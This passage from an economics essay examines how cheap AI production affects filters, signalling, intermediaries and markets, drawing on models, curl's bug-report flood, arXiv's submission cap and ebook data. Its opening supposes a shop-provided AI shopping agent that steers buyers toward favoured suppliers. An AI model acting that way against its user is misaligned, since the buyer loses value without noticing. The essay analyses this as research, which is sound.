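A skilled filter may still not serve the buyer's interests. Shahidi and colleagues write that people will want agents that are "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful", and they distinguish two kinds by who controls them. The user controls a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries their preferences from site to site, although a shop may restrict its access. The shop provides a "bowling-shoe" agent, like hired shoes at a bowling alley. This agent can use the shop's own data and takes no effort to set up, but it may steer customers towards what the shop wants to sell, or never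 check other shops' offers.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example looks only at 30 works from suppliers its owner favours, but is otherwise just as skilled. After the fall in average quality, the buyer gets $4.91 from using it. The buyer has good reason to use it, because searching alone yields only $0.38, but is still worse off than before cheap production began, when the figure was $5.38. A faithful agent would have given the buyer $6.39. The buyer could not easily notice the $1.48 difference, because that would mean checking the other 270 works.

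Competition might push agents to serve their users, since software is cheap to copy and many firms could offer agents. But Shahidi and colleagues think agents may end up like search engines and social media, free to use and funded by advertising.

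## The view that cheap production ruins the filters themselves

In the examples so far, filters keep working as output grows. The agent that checks 300 works, for instance, judges them just as well after average quality drops by half a point. Some economists think cheap production weakens the filters themselves, because it makes senders crowd out one another's messages, discourages people from sorting information for one another, and lets bad producers copy whatever used to distinguish good ones. If they are right, raising the cost of reaching an audience may make sense.

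### Senders who drown each other out

A message uses attention that its recipient could have given to another sender's. The sender doesn't pay for this, just as a fishing boat doesn't pay other boats for the fish it takes from shared waters. *Shouting to be heard in advertising* (Anderson and de Palma, 2010) models what happens when senders can also repeat themselves. In the model, a recipient examines a fixed number of messages, picked at random from all that arrive, and a sender gains nothing from being seen twice.

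Suppose that 100 firms would each earn 10 if a reader saw their message, that each copy costs 1 to send, and that the reader looks at 50 messages at random. If every firm sends one copy, each has a 50% chance of being seen and earns 4 on average after costs. But a firm that sends a second copy raises its chance to 75%, which is worth 2.5, so every firm has a reason to send more. They stop at three copies each, because a fourth would add only 0.96, less than it costs. The reader now receives 300 messages, each firm's chance of being seen is 42%, and its average profit is 1.2. The reader hears from only 42 firms on average, because some of the 50 messages are repeats.

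If a copy costs 3 instead, a second copy is worth 2.5 at most, so every firm sends one and earns 2. All the firms are better off than before, although each copy costs three times as much and they get none of the money back. Anderson and de Palma showed that this can also happen when some senders are more profitable than others. Raising the cost can even bring in more senders, because those who send the most cut back. In their 2012 paper *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age*, they concluded that advertising is excessive overall, although its allocation across sectors is optimal.

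Recipients also decide how much attention to give, and in *Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) they examine more messages when the average message is worth more to them. Raising the cost of sending can therefore lead people to open more of their mail, because it drives out the least valuable messages. But reducing the volume isn't always an improvement, since the market can also produce too few messages, or the wrong ones. A list that lets people refuse sales calls works better than banning the calls.

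AI makes it easier to repeat a message in a way these models don't cover. Mail software can delete identical copies, but a language model can word the same pitch in fifty different ways, and the recipient has to read some of each version to notice the repetition.

### Sorting that people do for each other

A lot of filtering happens without an editor or an algorithm. People repeat the recipes that worked and forget the others, so their friends hear a better selection than they would have found alone. McAdams (2026) modelled this process, which he calls social filtering, in *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas* and asked what happens to it when ideas become cheaper to produce.

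In McAdams's numerical example, one new idea in five is true. A person gains 4 by keeping a true idea and loses 2 by keeping a false one, so an idea is worth keeping if the chance that it is true exceeds one third. A new idea starts below that threshold, at 20%. But everyone who meets an idea also gets a private signal, a rough impression of whether it is true, and keeps the idea if the impression is good enough. With signals as noisy as the ones McAdams assumed, people keep about 42% of the true new ideas and 12% of the false ones. Out of 100 new ideas they keep about 8.5 true ones and 9.3 false ones, so 48% of what they keep is true.

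Suppose they pass these ideas on to a second group. Ideas from this source are already above the threshold, so the second group rejects one only if it makes a bad impression. The second group keeps 86% of the true ideas and 54% of the false ones, which leaves 7.3 true and 5.0 false, or 59% true. Nobody in either group is an expert, but ideas that people hear from others are more likely to be true than new ones because more people have had a chance to reject them.

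New ideas keep arriving and old ones become obsolete, so the share of true ideas in circulation settles where the two effects balance. If producers bring out ideas faster, more of what people know has passed only one check, and each idea comes up in fewer conversations before it becomes obsolete. The share of true ideas then falls, which makes other people's ideas less worth hearing. People spend less time on them and filter less, which lowers the share further.

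Whether people end up worse off depends on how good the new ideas are. If every idea were true, more of them would be better, as long as each was worth the effort of meeting it. If new ideas are so rarely true that they aren't worth that effort, faster production always lowers welfare. It can lower welfare even when new ideas are worth meeting. In the example, meeting a new idea is worth about 0.14 and the effort is only 0.01, but quadrupling production still lowers welfare from 3.12 to 2.00, because people lose more from worse conversations than they gain from extra ideas.

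McAdams then let producers choose how much to produce. They earn one unit of revenue each time someone keeps one of their ideas. The table shows the best steady state for three levels of production cost. It assumes that each unit of attention to other people's ideas costs the same, up to a maximum of 2.5 units.

| Production cost parameter | Share of circulating ideas that are true | Attention to other people's ideas | New ideas produced | Producers' profit | People's welfare |
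|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 67.1% | 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 1/9 | 66.3% | 2.5 | 2.72 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 1/10 | 49.9% | 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The first cut in production costs raises production and profits and makes people somewhat worse off. After the second, the share of true ideas can't stay above 65.8%, the level needed to make listening to others worthwhile. Everyone then gives others only the minimum attention, ideas stop spreading, and producers lose more than half their profit despite the lower costs.

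When McAdams cut the cost in the model from 1/8 to 1/10 in one step, people were better off at first, and the collapse came about five idea lifetimes later. It is therefore consistent with the model for readers to enjoy a flood of cheap content in its first years. Raising the cost back to 1/8 might not undo the damage, because the model also has a bad steady state at that cost, in which half of the ideas are false and welfare is 0.15.

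The sudden collapse depends on an assumption about attention, though. If attention gets gradually harder to supply as people use more of it, the same cut in costs lowers welfare by only 6%, from 2.30 to 2.17, and welfare does not collapse. McAdams chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data, so they show that a collapse is possible but not how likely it is.

He also assumed that people judge ideas independently. If they all looked an idea up on Wikipedia, or all asked the same AI assistant, they would make the same mistakes, and passing the idea on would filter nothing. In *When More Information Makes Us Less Informed*, from his university's Fuqua School of Business, McAdams said that AI might improve what circulates if people tell it what was useful, but that they would still have to evaluate information themselves.

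Paying producers more might not help. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* describes a similar trap, in which no reader chooses carefully and no producer tries to make good work. Suppose there are 20 items, a reader has time for half of them, and a good item is worth 1 more than a bad one. The reader then gains at most 5 by choosing carefully. If the effort of choosing subtracts 10, readers won't do it, and good producers will get no more views than bad ones, however much they are paid per view. The market can escape only if it becomes easier to tell good items from bad or the difference in their value grows.

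### When a good application costs everyone the same

Cheap production also threatens Spence's signals, which work only while they cost weak candidates more than strong ones. Suppose that sending a good application is worth 10 to any applicant, and that writing it costs an able writer 4 and a weak one 12. The able writer gains 6 by applying and the weak one would lose 2, so only able writers apply, and the employer can accept everyone without reading closely. If AI cuts both costs to 1, everyone applies and the employer can no longer use the applications to tell able writers from weak ones.

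Able writers lose from this even though applying has become easier for them. Suppose 50 able writers and 50 weak ones all apply for 50 places, each worth 10 to the winner, and the employer in effect chooses at random. Each writer has a 50% chance of a place, for an average gain of 4 after subtracting 1 for applying. Able writers used to gain 6, and half the places now go to weak writers. An able writer can't avoid this by refusing to use AI, because an application that took days now looks like one that took a minute. Economists have looked for this effect in cover letters on online job platforms.

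### Fees, deposits and taxes on volume

A fee can make entry expensive again, but it doesn't restore the old signal by itself, because it adds the same amount to everybody's costs. It works only together with a check that good work passes more often than bad work.

Suppose the employer interviews applicants, and 90% of able people and 30% of weak ones pass. After subtracting the writing cost of 1, applying is worth 8 on average to an able person and 2 to a weak one. Any fee between 2 and 8 therefore deters weak applicants while able ones still apply. A mediocre interview is enough because applicants know more about their own ability than the interviewer does, and the fee gives them a reason to act on it. The employer has to keep interviewing, or weak applicants will start applying again.

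A refundable deposit does the same thing at a lower cost to honest people. With a fee of 5, the able person's gain drops from 8 to 3. With a deposit of 5, which the employer returns to anyone who passes, it drops only to 7.5, while a weak applicant still loses 1.5 on average by applying. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communications* (Loder, van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes a similar scheme for email, called an attention bond, and finds that in certain limited cases it produces more welfare than even a perfect filter. This is because a bond can pay the recipient for reading an unwanted message, which a filter can only block.

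Timothy Van Zandt's *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* makes the general case for charging senders. Senders know what is in their messages and recipients don't, so a surcharge shifts screening to the better informed side. When communication is cheap, raising its cost benefits most recipients, but not all. It benefits every sender if the revenue is returned to senders in equal shares, or if senders know well enough who will want to hear from them.

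A tax on volume is meant instead to charge senders for the attention they use up. If a message goes to 1,000 people, and each spends five seconds dismissing it and values an hour at $15, it costs them about $21 in total. A tax of two cents per recipient would make the sender take that cost into account. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes such a tax on the volume of AI output. In its model, every consumer, including those who buy only human work, suffers a loss that grows with the amount of AI content on the market. If consumers are sensitive enough to this content, cheaper AI production lowers total welfare even though prices fall. At low sensitivity, welfare rises steadily. The result is hard to avoid once the model counts AI content as pollution however good it is. The tax has the same weakness, because it would charge a useful page as much as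 a useless one.

### Software projects that stopped paying for reports

The curl project maintains free software that many programs use to transfer data over the internet, and used to pay people who reported security holes. In 2025 it received a flood of AI-written reports that looked like thorough research but described faults that didn't exist. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU in *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The project ended the payments at the start of February 2026. Even Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for his use of AI, thought ending them was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

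By April the junk reports had gone. *High-Quality Chaos*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, even though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. When a reader asked what the project had done to improve quality, Stenberg replied, under his username bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Payment may still have mattered. In October, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the programme had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities because invalid AI-generated ones were overwhelming its reviewers. People could use the same improved tools on Google's software as on curl's, but Google was still offering money. The two projects differ in many other ways, however, so comparing them can't settle whether payment mattered.

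AI also made honest reports easier to check. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) notes that reports now often come with code that triggers the fault, which used to be hard to write and now takes a prompt or two. This code is a signal in Spence's sense, because someone who has invented a fault can't supply code that triggers it, however easy code becomes to write. The signal only works for claims that somebody can test by running code, and few cover letters or news stories make claims like that.

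Better reports did not end the congestion. With twice as many reports and three times the share of real vulnerabilities, curl had roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. By May, Stenberg was describing more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Curl then stopped accepting reports for all of July and asked researchers to hold their findings until August. The pause blocked good and bad reports alike, and Stenberg admitted that attackers probably wouldn't stop for the month.

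In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days. The project couldn't ignore the trivial ones, because another body in the system that catalogues vulnerabilities would list them anyway. So from 26 October it asked people to post minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them, and kept only the serious ones private. Over 90% of recent submissions had been less than serious. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this won't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time, but he hopes more people will share the work. The approach is closer to McAdams's social filtering than to a fee, and it depends on enough outsiders wanting to look at the reports.

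### A cap on scientific papers

arXiv is the largest site where scientists post papers before peer review. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, along with almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Volunteer moderators used to restrain the few people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, but AI has made it unclear how much that is. On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap while it improves its tools.

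Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, adds that nobody may have more than three active submissions and that rejected ones count towards the limit. An author who submits a weak paper can therefore lose half of the month's allowance, so the cap should make people with five drafts submit their best two, provided they can tell which those are.

The cap restricts prolific authors, whether or not their work is good. Avasthi objects that it ties the amount of science on record to volunteers' time. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from a question to a result in days, and she regards that as human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. On the blog *In the Dark*, telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to whoever submits the paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. The cap therefore restricts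 productive people who work alone the most, and an operation with fifty accounts could still post a hundred papers a month.

Submissions were already growing so fast that a fall in the first weeks would be weak evidence about quality. A cap can cut the number of papers without raising their average quality if authors choose badly which ones to submit, or if the junk comes from many people who submit one paper each.

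### Good newcomers

The usual objection to all these measures is that they also keep out good people who aren't yet known. A fee certainly can. Suppose success is worth only 4 instead of 10 to an able applicant, perhaps because she can take on less work. Applying is then worth 2.6 to her, so she won't pay a fee of 5. With a deposit of 5 she would still gain 2.1, if she can find the money. But either a fee or a deposit will keep away an able applicant whose background is so unusual that interviewers pass people like him only 30% of the time, because the employer's check can't distinguish him from a weak applicant.

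Such people matter most where success is hard to predict, as in the music market that Aguiar and Waldfogel studied. A fee makes senders act on what they know about their own work, but musicians know very little about which of their songs will be hits.

McAdams responds that a gatekeeper can help even without knowing which ideas are good. When fewer ideas get through, each gets more scrutiny, and that gain can exceed the loss of some good ideas. But this holds only if enough of the extra ideas are bad, and that can change quickly. The share of curl reports that were real rose from less than one in twenty at the start of 2026 to about one in six by April. A barrier designed for the earlier share would have stopped far more real reports in April.

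Barriers also differ in whom they burden most. A flat fee is hardest on someone with a single paper and little money, whereas a monthly cap doesn't affect that person and may bring the paper more attention. Charging from the third submission onward would have much the same effect while letting prolific authors pay to post more. But a spammer can pose as a newcomer under each new name and get the free submissions again, so the more a platform spares newcomers, the more it needs to verify identities.

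## The view that whoever filters gains power over buyers and sellers

Somebody has to set the fees, run the interviews and decide who counts as a newcomer, and everyone else depends on whoever does it. Economists who worry about that dependence are most concerned with gatekeepers, the intermediaries that producers must in practice go through to reach users.

Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, trace the gatekeeper's power to the scarcity of attention that Simon described, since whoever curates for other people influences what they see. Users, who want to see the items they value most, compete for that influence with advertisers, campaigners and sellers, who want users to look at their items.

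### How much bias a buyer will accept

Suppose product A is worth 10 to a buyer after subtracting the price, product B is worth 8, and finding A without help takes time worth 3. A free filter could recommend A, but B's seller pays it to recommend B. The buyer gets 8 by following the recommendation and only 7 by searching alone, so even a buyer who knows about the payment is better off staying with the filter. If searching alone took time worth only 1, the buyer would get 9 by doing so and would leave.

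The cost of doing without the filter therefore limits how much bias a buyer will tolerate, and abundance raises that cost. If a flood of poor products means that finding A takes time worth 6, the buyer will accept anything worth more than 4, even though the filter is no better than before. A buyer who sees only B and wrongly thinks the filter is impartial may accept even less, because they never learn what A is like. A cheap AI agent that worked only for the buyer would again reduce the bias the buyer tolerates.

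The buyer's dependence also gives the filter power over sellers. Suppose each seller earns 4 on a sale. B's seller will pay up to 4 for the recommendation, and A's seller has to match that offer to keep it. The filter can collect nearly 4 even if it recommends A. In that case the buyer loses nothing at first, but A's seller has less reason to keep making a good product.

### Advisers who earn commissions

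Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser, such as a broker or a doctor, who knows better than the customer which of two products is suitable. Each producer pays the adviser a commission per sale. The adviser also loses something, w, by selling an unsuitable product, perhaps through a fine, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The adviser recommends A whenever the chance that A is the more suitable product is at least

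1/2 − (A's commission − B's commission) / 2w.

If w is 100 and the commissions are 50 and 30, the adviser recommends A even when it has only a 40% chance of being the better match. If w is 25, a 10% chance is enough. Only the difference between the commissions matters, so commissions of 1,050 and 1,030 would distort the advice as much.

When the two products cost the same to make, the producers end up paying equal commissions and the advice is unbiased, however little the adviser cares about the customer. But in the model the producers' profits are proportional to w, the adviser's concern for the customer, so an adviser who cares half as much leaves them with half the profit.

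A producer whose product is cheaper to make has a larger margin and pays a higher commission. Some of the resulting bias is useful, because it moves sales towards the product that uses fewer resources. Ottaviani makes this case for kickbacks in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011). The argument holds only if the higher commission comes from lower costs. A producer can also afford a high commission because it overcharges, and *The Market for Conflicted Advice* lists studies in which financial advisers steered customers towards funds with high fees and recommended unsuitable products that paid them well.

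### Intermediaries that earn from visits

Many intermediaries earn money whenever a user looks at something, even if it isn't what the user came for. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, point to supermarkets that put bread and milk at the back and to magazines that make their articles hard to find among the advertisements. In their model, an intermediary knows which of two shops each buyer prefers and chooses how often to send people to that shop first. It announces this choice in advance, so nobody is deceived. People it sends to the wrong shop look around there and then go on to the right one.

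Suppose that 100 people all value a visit to shop 1 at 10 and a visit to shop 2 at 2, and that their costs of making a visit are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Shop 1 pays the intermediary 1 per visitor and shop 2 pays 3.

| | Always sends people to shop 1 first | Sends half to shop 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the intermediary | 100 | 73 |
| Visits to shop 1 | 100 | 73 |
| Visits to shop 2 | 20 | 47 |
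| Intermediary's income | 160 | 213 |
| Buyers' total surplus | 520 | 413 |

The intermediary loses more than a quarter of its users but earns a third more. It wouldn't gain by being wrong more than half the time, because people would then go straight to whichever shop it didn't recommend. It gains from diverting people only because the shop they like less pays more. If both shops paid the same, its income in this example would be 120 either way. Less popular shops often do pay more, as Hagiu and Jullien note, because popular shops can negotiate better terms. Shopping malls, for example, offer discounted rents to the big stores that attract crowds, and make most of their profit from the other stores.

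Diversion can help buyers indirectly. It sends each shop more visitors who are only mildly interested in its goods and quicker to walk away from a high price, so shops charge less. It also makes the profits of popular and unpopular shops more equal, which can keep more shops open. The journal version, *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), keeps the effect on prices as one of the two main motives it identifies for diversion. When prices and the number of shops are fixed, though, buyers are always best off with accurate directions.

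### Intermediaries that own one of the sellers

An intermediary may also sell products of its own. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping site in search results. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, find that the effect of such favouritism on the products depends on how sellers make money.

If sellers compete on price, a seller with more captive customers charges more. Suppose that two shops with no production costs would each charge $10 if an intermediary sent every buyer to the shop that suited them. The intermediary buys one of the shops and misdirects 15% of all buyers to it. In the model, its shop raises the price to $11 and earns 21% more, while the rival cuts its price to $9 and earns 19% less. Buyers lose about 13 cents on average, counting the poorer matches, although the worst-affected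 buyers lose $2. The rival may therefore lose far more than the typical buyer, and a regulator who looks only at average prices could miss most of the effect.

If sellers compete on quality, favouritism can instead help users. When a free map service funded by advertising improves, it attracts more users and earns more from each one. Guaranteed extra traffic therefore gives it a stronger reason to invest, while its rival invests less. Users gain if quality is cheap to improve and the two services are close substitutes, so that being sent to the less suitable one does them little harm, but they lose otherwise.

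Similar-sounding remedies have different effects in this model. A duty to give objective advice helps buyers in every case where bias hurts them. Requiring the intermediary to split its users equally between the two sellers leaves buyers worse off, whether sellers compete on price or on quality. It removes the bias, but each seller then has a guaranteed share of those users and competes only for the people who choose for themselves. Forcing the intermediary to sell its shop helps buyers when sellers compete on price, but harms them when sellers compete on quality, because the intermediary still sells its recommendation and takes part of the return on any improvement.

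### One honest filter for everybody

An AI system that takes no payments and favours nobody could still do harm if everyone relied on it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of how beliefs spread. Each person gets one rough impression of some fact, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of other people's, until everyone agrees. The ideal result is the plain average of all the first impressions, but the group usually settles on something else because some people have more influence than others.

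The AI adds a feedback loop in which it learns from people's current beliefs, people move their beliefs towards its answers, and it then learns from the changed beliefs. Its updating speed is the share of each new answer that comes from current beliefs. The rest comes from its previous answer.

Suppose two thirds of people in a society belong to a majority group, and everyone is ten times as likely to be linked to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other. The AI's training data represents the groups in proportion to their size. The paper's formula then gives these results.

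| | Majority's weight in the final belief |
|---|---|
| Ideal (its share of the population) | 67% |
| No AI | 78% |
| Slow AI (5% from current beliefs), used mostly by the minority | 73% |
| Fast AI (95% from current beliefs), used mostly by the minority | 86% |
| Fast AI, used equally by both groups | 71% |

In the two middle cases, members of the minority give the AI's answers a weight of 90% and members of the majority give them 5%. In the last case, everyone gives them 30%. The fast AI does harm when reliance is uneven because it picks up beliefs that the majority already dominates and passes them to the minority, while the majority gives its answers little weight.

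Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is a threshold for how fast the AI updates. Below it, some choices of training weights improve on having no AI, whatever the pattern of reliance and across a range of segregation. Above it, practically no choice does. This test is strict, since one bad pattern of reliance is enough to fail it, and the last row of the table shows that a fast AI can still help in a particular society. But a developer who doesn't know how different groups use the system can't rule out a bad pattern. Giving the minority extra weight in training doesn't always help either. When both groups use the AI equally but lightly, it helps only if segregation is moderate.

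They then compare one global system with several local ones. There are now two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. A local source learns about its topic from the group that knows it, as a local newspaper might, and that group also relies on it most. Local sources make beliefs more accurate than having no source, however fast they update. Replacing them with one global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

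Suppose each group in the same society gives 50% weight to its own local source and 30% to the other group's, and the sources update at a moderate speed. The informed group's information then carries 95% of the weight on the majority's topic and 83% on the minority's, where the ideal is 100% on both. With a global system, the two figures always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other.

That result depends on an assumption that favours the local sources. The global system must give each group the same weight on every topic, so it can't learn to give fishermen more weight on fish and nurses more weight on hospitals. A real AI system might do that to some degree. The model also leaves out new evidence arriving after the start and people checking answers against the facts, either of which would weaken the loop.

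### What might keep a filter honest

Competition can ease these worries, but its effect depends on whether intermediaries compete mainly for buyers or for sellers. If the buyer in the first example can reach an honest rival filter at a cost of 1, the biased filter has to recommend something worth at least 9. Hagiu and Jullien describe two extreme cases. If every shop works with all the intermediaries and each buyer uses only one, the intermediaries compete for buyers and give accurate directions. If each shop works with only one intermediary and buyers use several, the intermediaries compete for shops, and their directions may be worse than a monopolist's. By this reasoning, exclusive deals between shops and AI assistants would be a bad sign for buyers.

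Rival AI systems may not solve the problem posed by a single honest filter, either. If they all learn from the same pool of beliefs, a user who switches between them gets much the same errors. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case of several global systems to later research.

The option to switch limits a filter's power only if switching is easy. A filter that has learned a person's tastes is hard to replace, because a new one needs time to learn them. If that delay reduces an honest newcomer's value to the buyer in the example by 2.5, to 7.5, the buyer stays with the biased filter, which is worth 8. People also tend to stay with the filter already installed. De Cornière and Taylor cite press reports that Google paid $300 million to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser and $1 billion for similar rights on Apple's products, even though users can change the default. And buyers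 who can't tell that a filter is biased have no reason to look for another.

Disclosure is meant to deal with that. It does nothing in the first example, where the buyer already knows about the payment and stays because 8 is more than 7. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, disclosing the bias reduces it when sellers compete on price but doesn't remove it, because a slightly biased recommendation is still better than none. When sellers compete on quality, disclosure may change nothing, since the favoured product is better and users knowingly follow the advice.

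Disclosing commissions can even make advice worse. Inderst and Ottaviani find that disclosure lowers all commissions but lowers the lower-cost producer's most, so the adviser sells less of that producer's product. This is a loss if the adviser cares a lot about whether products suit customers, because the product was already selling too little. If the adviser cares little, it was selling too much, and disclosure helps. Ottaviani told Kellogg Insight that when a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, "disclosure is actually good policy". Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied two reforms in a highly regulated retirement market that narrowed the gap between the commissions on different products. Some of the changes in what people bought fitted biased advice, and others were harder to explain.

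The last reply is that users should pay for their own filters. According to Hagiu and Jullien, in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, platforms that charge for access have weaker incentives to divert their users. But the buyer in the example would pay at most 2 for an honest recommendation, because the biased one is free and worth 8, while B's seller would pay up to 4 to be recommended. A filter that already has the buyer's attention therefore earns more by selling the recommendation to the seller than by charging the buyer for an honest one. An honest newcomer that cost less than 2 to run could still win customers, provided they knew how much they were losing by using the free filter.

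*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) shows that when customers believe their adviser is impartial, producers charge nothing for the advice and recover the money through higher prices. The published version (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) adds that warier customers might accept commissions, because an adviser who is paid only when a sale goes through has more reason to find out which product suits the customer.

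Paid filters may also serve only some people. In Hagiu and Jullien's 2009 draft, an intermediary that can offer different versions of its service does best with just two, an accurate one for a fee and a cheaper or free one that is right half the time. The people who find searching most burdensome buy the accurate version. Meyer, Uhr and Loos (2023) warn that households with below-median wealth might avoid financial advisers who charge fixed fees.

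## What cheap AI production has done to markets for books, images and 3D models

How much these arguments matter depends partly on what cheap production has done to markets. The fullest evidence comes from ebooks on Amazon. Anyone can publish one there at almost no cost and without an editor's approval, and ratings and sales ranks give some idea of which books people read.

### Three times as many books

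Reimers and Waldfogel randomly sampled 331,360 ebooks, taking up to 160 per month from each of Amazon's 30 book categories from January 2020 to December 2025. They weighted the sample to represent the ten million English-language ebooks released in those six years. Monthly releases stayed at about 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel grew fastest, with nine times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. The early part of this surge does not appear in official counts of new ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify published books. Those counts fell between 2023 and 2024, because many people who self-publish ebooks never apply for an ISBN.

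Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a measure of how many people read a book. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they projected each book's total to six years after its release. To do this, they recorded every book's ratings on 6 February and 5 April 2026 and worked out how quickly ratings grow at each age. If books of a certain age typically have a quarter of their six-year total, a book of that age with 10 ratings counts as 40. They gave each unrated book a small expected number, based on how often unrated books of the same age picked up ratings between the two dates.

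For an earlier set of ebooks with sales estimates, the correlation between ratings and sales (both in logarithms) was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months. Ratings are therefore a good enough measure of sales to compare large groups of books, but a weak one for a single title. They are also a weaker measure for books from late 2025, which had been on sale for only a few months.

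Average usage fell after 2022, and it fell most in the categories that grew fastest. But the 600th most-used new book in a category each month has more readers than the 600th did before, because many more books compete for that position. The top 200 in each category are used no more than before. This roughly matches the bell curve example, in which the hundredth-best work improved and the very best did not.

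Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. They counted a book as an AI book unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human-written. A simple check on the result needs no detector. If people had kept writing as many books as in 2022 (1.29 million) and AI accounted for all the growth since, the AI share would be that growth divided by the total.

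| Year | Ebooks released | AI share according to the detector | AI share if all growth since 2022 came from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 27% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 30% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 58% |

The two estimates are close, and the detector found almost no AI text in books from 2020 to 2022.

Readers mostly ignore the AI books. After allowing for age, category and month of release, these books had 61% less usage than other books, and their star ratings were 0.2 lower. In one extreme case from the January version of the paper, an author had 456 titles in the eight subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel covered completely, and those titles had received 37 ratings in total.

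In 2025, AI books in those subcategories had 78% less usage than other books, compared with 89% less in 2023. The gap comes mostly from who uses AI, since in 2025 AI books had only 29% less usage than other books by the same author. Authors who first published after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, and established authors in about 10%. Among established authors, the less successful were more likely to use it. The remaining 29% gap may exist because AI makes a book worse, or because authors use it for the projects they care least about.

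### How the estimated gain to readers shrank

The paper's estimate of what readers gained fell sharply between versions. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could raise consumer surplus from books by "a quarter to a half" in the long run if releases stay at the new, higher level. They compared all books from 2020–2022 with all books from 2023–2025, without trying to detect which ones involved AI. The later books were less used on average, so surplus would have fallen by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same. Because the number actually rose from 3.6 million to 6.7 million, surplus increased by 21%. Doubling the earlier number would give a gain of 24%, and tripling it would give 53%.

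The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates the paper, summarised it on 1 May in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). The summary gives the same scenarios but much smaller gains, about 5% for the actual increase and 10% for a tripling. The loss with equal numbers is still 13%, so the calculation behind the summary must have put a lower value on additional titles. The summary doesn't explain the change.

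In the revision dated May 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel instead estimated how much surplus readers would lose if the books with detected AI text were removed from each year's releases. They found that the AI books raised surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. In the abstract of a still later version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* with "Usage" in place of "Quality", Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly" and give no figure.

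The January estimate was high partly because it attributed every difference between the two periods to AI. The AI books added less than 4% a year on average over 2023–2025, so most of the 21% must have come from something else. Some of it may have come from the projection of young books' ratings, which Reimers and Waldfogel also changed. In January they had two readings only a month apart. The May figures are a better guide to what AI books added, although they include books that the authors would have written without AI. That error is probably small, because established authors kept up their output of books without AI text and published the AI books as well.

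The 7.2% is easier to judge in a simpler form. The model has a parameter σ, between 0 and 1, for how closely books substitute for one another. If AI books have a share a of all usage, and most people read few new books, the gain from having them is approximately

(1 − a)^−(1 − σ) − 1.

Reimers and Waldfogel set σ, which measures how closely one book substitutes for another, at 0.443, a value from their earlier work on reviews. At that value, a gain of 7.2% implies that AI books, which were 53% of the titles in 2025, had about 12% of the usage. With the same 12% of usage, the gain would be only 3.2% if σ were 0.75, where one book is nearly as good as another, and 9.8% if σ were 0.25.

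In the same model, if the AI books disappeared, about 43% of their usage would shift to human-written books and the rest would be lost. Human authors therefore have about 5% fewer readers than they would without AI, while readers gain 7%. A 5% loss would be hard to see in monthly averages.

Like the simpler logit formula, this one leaves out the time readers spend avoiding bad books. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin call this assumption free disposal in *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about the January version. The Conversable Economist blog post *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the May version, that more middling books are a modest gain if people can easily ignore the poor ones. That condition is demanding because the gain is small. If a reader gets $100 of surplus a year from new books, AI books add $7.20.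 At $15 an hour, 29 minutes of extra browsing a year would cancel that. The 7.2% gain also applies only to each year's new releases. Readers can choose older books too, so the gain is a smaller share of what they get from reading as a whole.

### Whether human authors earn less

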